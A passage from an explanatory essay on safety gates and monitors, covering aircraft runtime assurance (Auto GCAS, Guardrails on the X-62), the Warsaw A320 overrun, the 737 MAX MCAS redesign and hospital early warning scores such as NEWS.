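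Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they replace or retrain the main controller. Hobbs and Li describe this as a "white-box" system, whose workings engineers fully understand, supervising a "black box." Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning. It uses one fixed maneuver, which engineers could check in advance and which pilots recognize from their training.

The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that forecasts the recovery path. An inaccurate forecast can make the monitor switch too late, and forecasts that look further ahead are more sensitive to errors. Even when the guarantee holds, the aircraft may not complete its mission, because a neural network that keeps diving toward the ground would trigger one recovery after another.

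Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the danger signal disappears, control of an aircraft near the limit can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which may wear out the aircraft's moving parts. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground.

A second monitor can conflict with the first. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to midair collisions, which Auto GCAS doesn't address and could even cause by pulling up. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft therefore chooses among nine maneuvers, including one that pushes the nose down, which could be fatal near the ground.

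One solution is to design both systems together, so that each considers only maneuvers that are safe for the other. This gives better results but costs more and takes longer. The alternative is to keep the monitors separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, which makes each part easier to verify. But an aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may then enter forbidden airspace. The laboratory demonstrated a combined ground and midair system in 2017, but the lack of a suitable data link between aircraft held back its introduction.

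### Mixing the pilot's commands with the backup's

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a system called Guardrails takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A pilot tried to break altitude and g-force limits and to fly through a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

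Guardrails continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. It calculates a margin h, which reaches zero when that maneuver can only just keep the aircraft within its limits. The margin determines a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the command comes from the backup:

```
λ = e^(−β × h)
command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command
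```

The constant β controls how close the aircraft gets before the backup has a noticeable effect. If h falls below zero, λ stays at 1. Suppose β is 1 and the aircraft is descending toward the altitude floor. The pilot asks for 0.5 g, which would steepen the descent, while the backup asks for 2 g.

| Margin h | λ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.57 g |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.70 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
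| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.41 g |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 g |

In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above and below that range. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. λ fell quickly when he turned away from a limit. In the geofence test, λ stayed close to 1 for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll toward the boundary, and the aircraft kept flying alongside it.

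Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, despite small violations. Guardrails limits the g-force simply by cutting off any command above 4 g or below 0.2 g. The measured force briefly went outside those limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. The aircraft also bobbed gently near the altitude limits as λ rose and fell. Reducing the pilot's share of control would have damped this motion, but the team chose to preserve his authority.

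The command, like the payment agent's score, is a weighted average. The score combined considerations with fixed weights, so confidence could make up for irreversibility. Guardrails instead combines two commands, and the pilot's weight falls to zero at the edge of the safe region, where even the pilot's most forceful command has no effect. It also bases λ on the smallest margin to any limit, so being 4,000 feet below the ceiling can't make up for being at the floor.

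These features make Guardrails a gate that takes control gradually. During the transition, the pilot's input still affects the command. At a margin of 1 in the example, asking for 0 g instead of 0.5 g reduces the resulting command from 1.05 g to 0.74 g. A larger β makes the transition narrower, and with a very large β the pilot keeps almost full control until the margin is nearly gone, which is practically the same as switching.

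Averaging commands can also be dangerous, because a compromise between two safe actions can be unsafe. If the pilot steers left around a mountain and the backup steers right, the average may steer the aircraft straight at it. Guardrails relies on the backup taking over fully while its route is still open, and on the model being accurate enough to identify that moment.

Gradual intervention suits an aircraft that has to fly along a boundary for minutes at a time, because repeated full recoveries would make the flight impossible. It suits a low-level attack less well, because the backup starts to affect the controls while the pilot is still flying safely. In the tests, guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and pilots had disabled earlier F-16 warning systems for coming on too soon.

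## Two airliner rules fed misleading readings: Warsaw 1993 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Auto GCAS won't act when its monitors detect a fault in the equipment it depends on, but a monitor can detect only the faults its designers thought to check for. In two airline cases, the software followed its rule as written, with disastrous results. The first was a wrong block in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 kept its spoilers and thrust reversers locked for nine seconds after its first main wheels touched the runway, and it ran off the end. The second was a series of wrong passes in 2018 and 2019, in which software on two Boeing 737 MAX jets repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing. The two crashes killed 346 people.

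Both rules tested a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the fact the designers cared about. The A320 used compressed landing gear as a sign that the plane was on the ground, and the 737 MAX used the position of a small vane as a sign that the plane was close to a stall.

### What the lock on the reversers prevents

A thrust reverser redirects part of an engine's airflow forward to slow the aircraft after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and cut its lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on the wheels so the brakes can grip. Deploying either one in the air is dangerous.

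Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, left Bangkok on 26 May 1991. About 15 minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 25,000 feet, its left thrust reverser deployed. According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, a US Federal Aviation Administration account of the accident, air from the reverser disrupted the flow over the left wing. In simulations, that wing lost a quarter of its lift. The pilots could have recovered only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died.

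The 767 already had two locks on each reverser. The first was a valve that kept hydraulic pressure away from the reverser in flight, controlled by switches that sensed whether the aircraft was on the ground. The second was a valve that a spring held in the "stow" position, so that any pressure reaching it would push the reverser closed. But if a sensor detected in flight that part of the reverser had crept out of place, the first valve opened briefly so that pressure could push that part back. During those moments, only the second valve kept the pressure from deploying the reverser.

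Investigators found that a short circuit could have moved the second valve to "deploy" at such a moment. Wires for both locks ran through the same bundles, so damage to one bundle could have disabled both locks, much as poor maintenance disabled both breakers at Salem. This remains a hypothesis. The University of Bielefeld's *The Lauda Air B767 Accident* quotes the official finding that the specific cause of the deployment "has not been positively identified."

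Before 1991, the industry had good reason to think an in-flight thrust reverser deployment was survivable. Pilots had reported more than 100 of them on various models, without serious loss of control. Boeing had also demonstrated one on the 767, but only at 220 knots with the engine idling. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA accepted Boeing's analysis for other conditions. Engines on older designs hang well below the wing, but the 767's sit almost directly in front of it, so at high power the reversed air went over the wing instead of under it.

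The FAA afterward required a third lock. It now considers a safeguard for such aircraft adequate if it makes an unwanted reverser deployment so unlikely that none is expected in the life of the fleet. A reverser that opens late on landing usually means the aircraft needs some more runway, so a strict gate is sensible here.

### The A320's conditions

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the A320's gates in 1993. Each main landing gear leg has a shock absorber, called a strut, which counted as compressed once it carried at least 6,300 kilograms. The pilots also had to select the spoilers and the reversers.

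```
spoilers extend if   both main struts are compressed
                 or  wheels on both main legs turn faster than 72 knots

reversers open if    both main struts are compressed

wheel brakes work if wheels on both main legs turn faster
                     than 80% of a computed reference speed
```

The spoilers could deploy under either of two conditions and the reversers under only one, which fits the greater danger of a reverser deploying in flight. Both the left and right landing gear had to meet each condition. This protects against a single faulty switch that indicates "ground" in midair, but it also means that one landing gear leg can keep both systems from deploying.

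The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers or reversers, even in an emergency. They could bypass the wheel-speed condition on the brakes by switching off the anti-skid system, but that would be unattractive on a wet runway because the system keeps the wheels from locking.

### Nine seconds

Lufthansa Flight 2904 reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a cold front crossed the airport. Two aircraft that had just landed reported windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, and the Lufthansa pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, which would have given them a headwind of about 10 knots. But the wind had swung behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots.

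The pilots banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. The flight recorder gives this sequence:

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main gear touches | 770 m |
| 3 | Nose gear touches | 1,028 m |
| 4 | Pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 9 | Left strut compresses | 1,525 m |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m |
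| 14 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

The pilot flying had tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact. When they didn't work, he asked the other pilot to help. The brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left strut compressed, by which time the aircraft had used almost two thirds of the runway.

The A320 hit an embankment 90 meters beyond the end of the runway and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, two died and 51 suffered serious injuries. The impact killed the captain in the right-hand seat. The passenger who died had broken bones in the impact and probably lost consciousness before he could leave his seat.

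### Working switches, wrong conclusion

Nothing in the report suggests that the strut switches were broken. The left strut wasn't compressed because the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996), an engineer with past connections to Airbus, reconstructs the forces from the recorded speeds and his own aerodynamic estimates. When the nose came down at 149 knots, the wings were still producing about 49.5 tonnes of lift. The aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes, which left about 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both main struts.

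By this estimate, even a perfectly level landing at that speed would have met the condition about four seconds late. The strut condition measures weight on the wheels, which is a good substitute for contact with the ground at normal landing speeds. At Warsaw the aircraft was moving fast enough that its wheels could be on the ground without bearing enough weight to meet the condition.

The rule was also circular. Spoilers reduce lift and so put more weight on the wheels, but the A320's strut condition kept them shut until that weight was already there. Spoilers matter more in a faster landing, yet the strut condition keeps them shut for longer.

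The wheel-speed condition provided a second route, but it failed too. Several millimeters of water covered parts of the runway, and three of the four main tires had badly worn treads. The tires aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water, and couldn't spin up normally. Leyman adds that the light load on the wheels made aquaplaning more likely. High speed and a wet runway undermined both conditions, even though they seem independent because one measures force and the other rotation.

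A different kind of measurement might have helped where extra strut switches would not, because the switches would all have detected the same uncompressed strut. The aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height from a reflected radio signal, read zero feet for eight of the first nine seconds and two feet for the other. A radio altimeter can also fail and should not release a reverser on its own, but here it correctly showed that the aircraft was on the ground when the other two conditions did not.

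### How much of the accident the gate explains

The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The pilots had a display of the actual wind and didn't act on it. They switched off the weather radar, which could have shown them the front, and didn't work out whether the runway was long enough for their speed. When they touched down fast and far along the runway, they could still have taken off again, but they tried to brake. The pilot flying was taking a check flight after 90 days without flying, and the commission thought the captain examining him had given him too much independence.

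The commission also named design features that limited the use of the braking systems, and a manual that allowed pilots to add 20 knots for windshear without explaining how to calculate the longer landing distance. The tower's wind data were late, and the published airport information left out the embankment.

Leyman calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different. The runway was 2,800 meters long.

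| Change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Spoilers and brakes respond when one main leg and the nose gear are down | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning, so the delay also disappears | about 2,350 m |
| Speed and tailwind within Lufthansa's limits, so both struts compress in time | 2,225 m |

A better rule would therefore have saved the aircraft with about 55 meters to spare, which is less than the likely error in such a reconstruction. Flying within the limits would have saved it by a comfortable margin. Leyman concludes that the crew's decisions, the system's design and the airport conditions were all causes, and that singling one out isn't useful.

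That seems fair, but it doesn't justify the gate. By Leyman's calculation, the strut logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and Lufthansa's manual allowed 20. The 3-knot margin is very thin in gusty wind, which is when pilots add speed. Airbus's manual allowed only 15, so its engineers may have thought the margin was 8. Whether a gate's setpoint is reasonable can therefore depend on the operating rules.

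### Partial action on partial evidence

The commission recommended that Airbus examine ways for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the conditions weren't met. In August 1996 the French civil aviation authority mandated a different change, ordering airlines to activate a function called "phased lift dumping" (DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996)). This function extends the spoilers partway when only one main landing gear is compressed.

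The FAA proposed the same change for American aircraft in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997) and finalized it in the 1998 directive of the same name. Neither regulator mentions Warsaw, but both describe the same problem, a delay in slowing down after landing in a strong crosswind or on a contaminated runway. The FAA estimated the cost at $1,020 per aircraft.

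Airbus' *Safety First* (2010), a safety magazine for airlines, gives the conditions for partial spoiler extension at that time. One main gear had to be on the ground, and the pilots had to have selected reverse on at least one engine, with the other engine's thrust lever at idle or below. The Warsaw flight would have met these conditions when its pilots selected reverse, five seconds before the left strut compressed. Even partly raised spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, so the left strut would probably have compressed sooner.

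The rule now allows stronger actions only on stronger evidence. One compressed strut is weaker evidence of a landing than two, so it permits a weaker action, which does less damage if the evidence is wrong. The pilots' selection of reverse thrust is further evidence, since they would be very unlikely to choose it in the air.

The A320's spoiler logic has also caused accidents in other ways. In *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that spoilers had failed to extend in several overruns because one thrust lever was above idle. Automatic braking depended on the spoilers, so the aircraft lost that too. The logic used lever position as a proxy for whether the pilots meant to stop, so a pilot who left one lever slightly forward gave it a misleading reading.

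Airbus also found cases where the rule let the spoilers extend when it should not have. If pilots left the thrust levers too far forward, the spoilers stayed down at touchdown and the aircraft could bounce. If the pilots then pulled the levers back within three seconds of first contact, the spoilers extended fully while the aircraft was 5 to 15 feet in the air, and it dropped onto the runway. Airbus traced 15% to 20% of hard landings to spoilers that extended during a bounce.

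Its new software let the spoilers extend with the levers in more positions, so it wrongly blocks them less often after landing. It also raised the spoilers partway at the first touchdown to keep the aircraft from bouncing. When Airbus simulated about a dozen severe cases, the average force of the second impact fell from 3.2 g to 1.7 g. The change thus reduced both kinds of error, which moving a single setpoint rarely does.

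Manufacturers are still adjusting these rules. In a letter published by the Swiss accident investigation board (STSB), Airbus Canada describes new spoiler software that it released in July 2024 for another jet, the BD500. This change instead tightens the rule by lowering the highest thrust-lever position at which the spoilers can deploy, so that they are less likely to come up during a takeoff with the wrong thrust setting.

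### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. When the wings meet the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engine housings add lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity. The control column then becomes easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but certification rules require the pull to get harder. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

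In its original form, MCAS acted under three conditions:

```
push the nose down if  the measured angle of attack is above a threshold
                  and  the flaps are up
                  and  the autopilot is off
```

The aircraft has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack. On a given flight, only one of its two flight control computers ran MCAS, and that computer used only the vane on its own side.

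One activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the measured angle of attack was still too high. Nothing limited the number of repeats, so a vane stuck at a high reading produced a series of nose-down commands. If the pilots canceled only part of each command, the stabilizer ended up further toward nose-down every time.

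An earlier version of MCAS had a better gate. According to a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, Boeing first designed the system for unusual high-speed maneuvers, and it acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without any unusual g-force. Boeing therefore removed the g-force condition, and it quadrupled the movement because the stabilizer has less effect in slower air. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they removed the only check on a faulty vane reading and made the consequences of such a reading much worse.

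Boeing also disabled one of the pilots' usual overrides while MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but a pilot near a real stall would be pulling back, which would have stopped MCAS too. The pilots could still disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two switches on the center console, but Boeing had not described MCAS in their manual.

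### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The first 737 MAX to crash belonged to Lion Air. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the fault to a secondhand angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. Mechanics installed it on 28 October 2018, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used the cutoff switches and trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. The crew reported other warnings to maintenance but did not mention the continuous stall warning or their use of the switches.

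The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610. The false reading set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and MCAS began to act once the flaps were up. It stopped when the pilots extended the flaps again and resumed when they retracted them. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea less than 12 minutes after takeoff, and all 189 people on board died.

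Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after takeoff, its left vane read almost 75 degrees, which is impossible for an airliner in normal flight, while the right one read about 15. The pilots knew about the Lion Air accident and used the cutoff switches after two activations, but they had canceled only part of the movement, so the nose was still heavy. With the engines still at takeoff power, the aircraft accelerated until the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn.

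The recorded data indicate that the pilots then turned the electric motor back on and made two brief corrections. About five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer down again, and they could not recover. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false reading on electrical defects in the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought instead that a bird had probably struck the vane. It also thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

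Boeing's safety analysis had relied on pilots to notice when the rule wrongly let the system activate and to correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, without reproducing the failed sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor failure that triggered the system also produced a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, which made the problem harder for the crews to find among several alarms.

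At Warsaw, the sensors were accurate, but the designers drew the wrong conclusion from their readings. On the 737 MAX, a high angle of attack is a reliable sign of an approaching stall, but the measurement was false. A second sensor of the same kind can expose a false measurement, but it can't correct a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate one.

### The redesign, item by item

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020 after Boeing had changed the software.

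MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes. Boeing says it will not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. According to the FAA's directive, the software then turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and notifies the pilots. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and about 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this change alone would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight.

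Comparing the two vanes reduces wrong passes but increases wrong blocks. Suppose each vane gives a falsely high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. If MCAS used one vane, it would misfire about that often. If it needed both, and they failed independently, it would misfire on fewer than 1 flight in 10 billion. But it would be off on about 2 flights in 100,000, because a fault in either vane would disable it. When two readings disagree, the software cannot identify the wrong one, so it cannot keep working from the good one, as a reactor's two-of-four vote can with its remaining good sensors.

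Without MCAS, the control column feels lighter than the certification rules intend when the pilots approach a stall in manual flight with the flaps up, so they could pull too far. A failed vane may also set off false stall and airspeed warnings, which would leave the aircraft without MCAS when the crew was most distracted. But EASA flew the aircraft in tests without MCAS and confirmed that it was stable and had no tendency to pitch up. If so, blocking MCAS when it should act does little harm, and preventing that was never worth the danger of letting it act on a false reading.

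MCAS also now acts only once each time the measured angle rises above the threshold, and it can't act again until the angle returns to normal. This doesn't prevent a first misfire, but a stuck vane can no longer cause a second. The aircraft loses some protection if a real high angle persists and the pilots trim the nose back up, because MCAS will not push it down again.

The third change limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that the pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch by pulling on the column, without touching the trim switches. This reduces the harm done when the rule wrongly lets MCAS act, but not how often that happens. In a real approach to a stall, the limit might make MCAS correct less than it otherwise would.

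The last two changes matter most when the comparison fails. If ice or a maintenance mistake affected both vanes in the same way, both could give the same false reading and MCAS would act. It would then make only one limited movement, which the pilots could counter with the column. The comparison alone would have prevented both crashes, but the aircraft would then have depended on the two vanes never failing together.

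Other required changes dealt with faults outside MCAS. The two flight computers now check each other's stabilizer commands, and Boeing had to separate some of the wiring so that one damaged bundle could not move the stabilizer unexpectedly. The Lauda Air accident had exposed a similar weakness in the 767's reverser wiring almost 30 years earlier. The FAA also required a working alert for when the vanes disagree. The original alert had not worked on most 737 MAX aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly linked it to an optional display that few airlines bought.

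EASA wanted a third source for the angle of attack, and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle from other flight data. In December 2022, the US Congress required the 737 MAX fleet to have this system within three years after the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10. Because the system doesn't use a third vane, a bird strike, ice or calibration error that makes a vane's reading wrong is less likely to affect the calculated angle.

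## Hospital warning systems: single triggers against total scores

Some hospitals use a gate, calling an emergency team when any one vital sign is badly abnormal. Others use a weighted score, adding up points for all the signs. Researchers can apply both rules to the same patients' records, and hospital wards produce enough cases to count how often each rule is right, whereas accidents like the one at Warsaw are too rare.

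Each rule determines whether a patient stays in routine care or a nurse calls for help. If leaving the patient in routine care counts as the action, failing to call for a patient who is about to collapse is a wrong pass, and calling for a stable patient is a wrong block. A needless call seldom does that patient much harm, but it takes a doctor away from someone else.

### One abnormal sign

Medical emergency team (MET) criteria are a set of gates, used mainly in the United States and Australia. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, give a typical list. A nurse calls the team if any of these is true:

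- Something threatens the patient's airway.
- The patient stops breathing, or takes fewer than 5 or more than 30 breaths a minute.
- The heart stops, or the pulse is below 40 or above 140 beats a minute.
- Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, is below 90.
- The patient suddenly becomes less conscious, or has repeated or prolonged seizures.
- A member of staff is seriously worried for any other reason.

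Some patients' usual blood pressure would trigger a call at every measurement, so doctors can change the limits for an individual. Monash Health's *Modifications to MET call criteria* (2024) cites a hospital where doctors did this for 768 of 45,912 admissions over 17 months. These changes override the gates in advance for one patient and leave them unchanged for everyone else.

### Points for every sign

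British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians of London published in 2012. The college revised it in 2017 as NEWS2, and the National Health Service in England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019. A nurse measures seven things and gives each of them points:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
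| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Receiving extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
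| Consciousness | alert | | | anything else |

NEWS2 keeps these values but also gives 3 points for new confusion and adds a second oxygen scale for patients with a type of respiratory failure in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood.

The highest possible total is 20. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review by a clinician, and a total of 7 calls for a team with critical care skills. A score of 3 on any single sign also prompts a review, whatever the total. Like *Epi-Logic*, NEWS and NEWS2 are therefore hybrid rules that combine a weighted score with single-factor triggers.

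Two patients illustrate what each part does. Neither is receiving extra oxygen.

| Measurement | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.8 | 0 | 38.4 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | 0 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 70 | 0 | 95 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
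| Total | | 3 | | 5 |

Patient B, who may have an infection, reaches the score threshold with no alarming values and would not meet any of the vital-sign limits for a call in the typical MET list. Patient A, whose very slow breathing might come from too much morphine, has a total of only 3. This patient would stay in routine care under the weighted score alone, and a doctor would come only because of the single-sign rule.

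If Patient A's breathing slowed further, to 4 breaths a minute, the MET criteria would trigger a call, but the total score would still be 3, because a single sign can add at most 3 points, however extreme it is. Slow breathing rarely remains the only problem for long, however. Putting the patient on oxygen adds 2 points and drowsiness adds 3, so the total would soon reach 5 or more.

The designers could have made every 3 on a single sign trigger an alert by lowering the total-score threshold from 5 to 3, without a separate rule, but this would have produced far more alerts. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds*, counted alerts among 258,678 scores at a Birmingham hospital, using each patient's first score of the day. A threshold of 5 produced 13,793 alerts, and a threshold of 3 produced 53,713. Keeping the threshold at 5 and adding the single-sign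 rule produced 21,833. The separate rule therefore guarantees an alert for every 3 with about 40% as many alerts as the lower threshold, which illustrates Besanson's point about thresholds in practice.

### What the single-sign rule finds

The group that developed NEWS adopted the single-sign rule by consensus. The score's weights come from an earlier system, whose designers chose them so that the total would predict death within 24 hours, not so that a 3 on one sign would mean more danger than, say, a 2 and a 1 on two others.

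Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, tested the rule on 942,887 sets of observations from a hospital in Portsmouth. They looked for death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours of each set. The table gives the odds of death relative to a total of 5:

| Total | Any sign at 3? | Calls a doctor under the NEWS rules? | Odds ratio for death |
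|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | either | yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0.53 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.38 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.26 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.20 |

A patient like A, with a total of 3 from one sign, had about a quarter of the odds of death of a patient with a total of 5, yet both get the same response. Patients with a total of 4 from smaller abnormalities were at higher risk than those with a 3 from one sign, though that difference could be due to chance, and only the patients with the 3 are referred to a doctor. Among patients with the same total, those with a sign scored 3 were at somewhat higher risk, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

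Adding the single-sign rule to a threshold of 5 would have raised the number of calls by 40%, from 220 to 307 a day. The number of events preceded by a call would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or one more event about every 11 days. Over those 11 days, staff would have received nearly a thousand extra calls, many of them repeats for the same patient.

The gain looks better as a share of missed events. The threshold alone missed 6.4% of events, and adding the extra rule reduced this to 3.7%, so the rule caught about two fifths of the events the total had missed. Whether that justifies 87 more calls a day depends on what the doctors would otherwise be doing and whether a call would have changed the outcome.

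Jarvis and colleagues think that 3 points is too mild a setpoint for a single trigger, but that more extreme values should bring help regardless of the total. In their data, a temperature of 35°C or less already qualifies, because it carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5, although it was rare. The single-sign rule took its setpoints from a scale made for adding up points, so there was no particular reason to expect them to work as gates.

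The Portsmouth figures may underestimate the danger of a single bad sign. The hospital encouraged staff to call a doctor whenever they were worried, though it didn't require them to call for a single bad sign, and one startling value worries people more than several mild ones. If patients with one startling value got help sooner, fewer of them would have died. Several of the study's authors had helped develop the score that NEWS is based on, and some of them or their wives held shares in the company that sold the hospital's recording software. One author had also belonged to the group that adopted the rule the study criticizes.

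Lowering the threshold for the total score is a simpler way to catch more patients than using single triggers, and the Birmingham data allow a comparison of the two. The events counted are death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Rule | Alerts | Events found (of 580) | Extra alerts per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | |
| Total of 5 or more, or any sign at 3 | 21,833 | 288 | 402 |
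| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | 254 |

Both changes add many alerts, but lowering the threshold adds fewer for each additional event it finds. The figure of 402 is imprecise because the single-sign rule found only 20 more events, but it is consistent with the Portsmouth result that the total score contains most of the information.

A Belgian study of frail patients, *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion with a different score. It followed 511 patients with a median age of 85 in three hospitals. GEWS adds pain to the measurements and adjusts the limits for old age. Over ten days on a 24-bed ward, adding a single-sign trigger to a GEWS threshold of 5 would find about one more event and set off about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. For NEWS on the same patients, the single-sign rule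 raised the number of alerts from 523 to 879, or roughly ten extra alerts for each additional correct one.

Ten or 14 is far below the 402 in Birmingham, mostly because the Belgian study defined events much more broadly. In 91% of its events, a doctor had started an urgent treatment, such as oxygen or antibiotics, or sent the patient to surgery. An alarm is much more likely to precede one of these interventions than a death.

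Baeyens and colleagues recommend that when a single sign scores 3, the nurse should immediately measure all the signs again, in case the abnormality was temporary, rather than call a doctor on that sign alone. Jarvis and colleagues likewise suggest observing such patients more often without calling a doctor. Both responses, like partly raising the A320's spoilers, are weaker actions taken on weaker evidence.

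### Forty-four sets of gates against one score

Smith and colleagues compared NEWS with 44 published sets of MET criteria on 2,245,778 sets of observations from 103,998 admissions, again in Portsmouth. They left out criteria other than vital signs, such as staff concern, because a worried nurse can call for help under either system.

The sets of criteria flagged between 19.6% and 71.2% of the observations that preceded an event. The most sensitive set also flagged 28.5% of the observations not followed by an event. Most of this variation comes from where the hospitals set their limits. For example, one Scandinavian set has three versions, which allow 6 to 32, 8 to 30 or 10 to 28 breaths a minute, and their limits for pulse and blood pressure differ in the same way.

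| Rule | Flagged when an event followed | Flagged when none followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates with extreme limits (6–32 breaths) | 32.7% | 2.6% |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 44.5% | 2.6% |
| Gates with standard limits (8–30 breaths) | 42.4% | 4.7% |
| NEWS of 6 or more | 56.0% | 4.8% |
| Gates with milder limits (10–28 breaths) | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 66.8% | 8.6% |

At the same false-alarm rate of 2.6%, NEWS flagged 44.5% of the observations before an event, while the gates flagged 32.7%. Relaxing the gates' limits raised their share to 55.7%, about the same as NEWS at a threshold of 6, but with nearly three times as many false alarms. For each of the 44 sets of hospital criteria, some NEWS threshold would have found more events at the same false-alarm rate.

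That result fits the argument for adding up evidence about one hidden quantity, in this case how close the patient is to collapse. Many illnesses change several vital signs slightly before they change any one severely, and gates discard those slight changes.

The exact weights seem to matter less than adding the signs together. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues replaced the points with a count of how many signs were outside the normal range. Alerting staff at a count of 3 would have given warning of 93.1% of events, compared with 92.6% for NEWS at a total of 5, but would have produced 15% more alerts. The count predicted events better than the full versions of 35 other published scores. Dawes had found much the same with equal weights in other fields.

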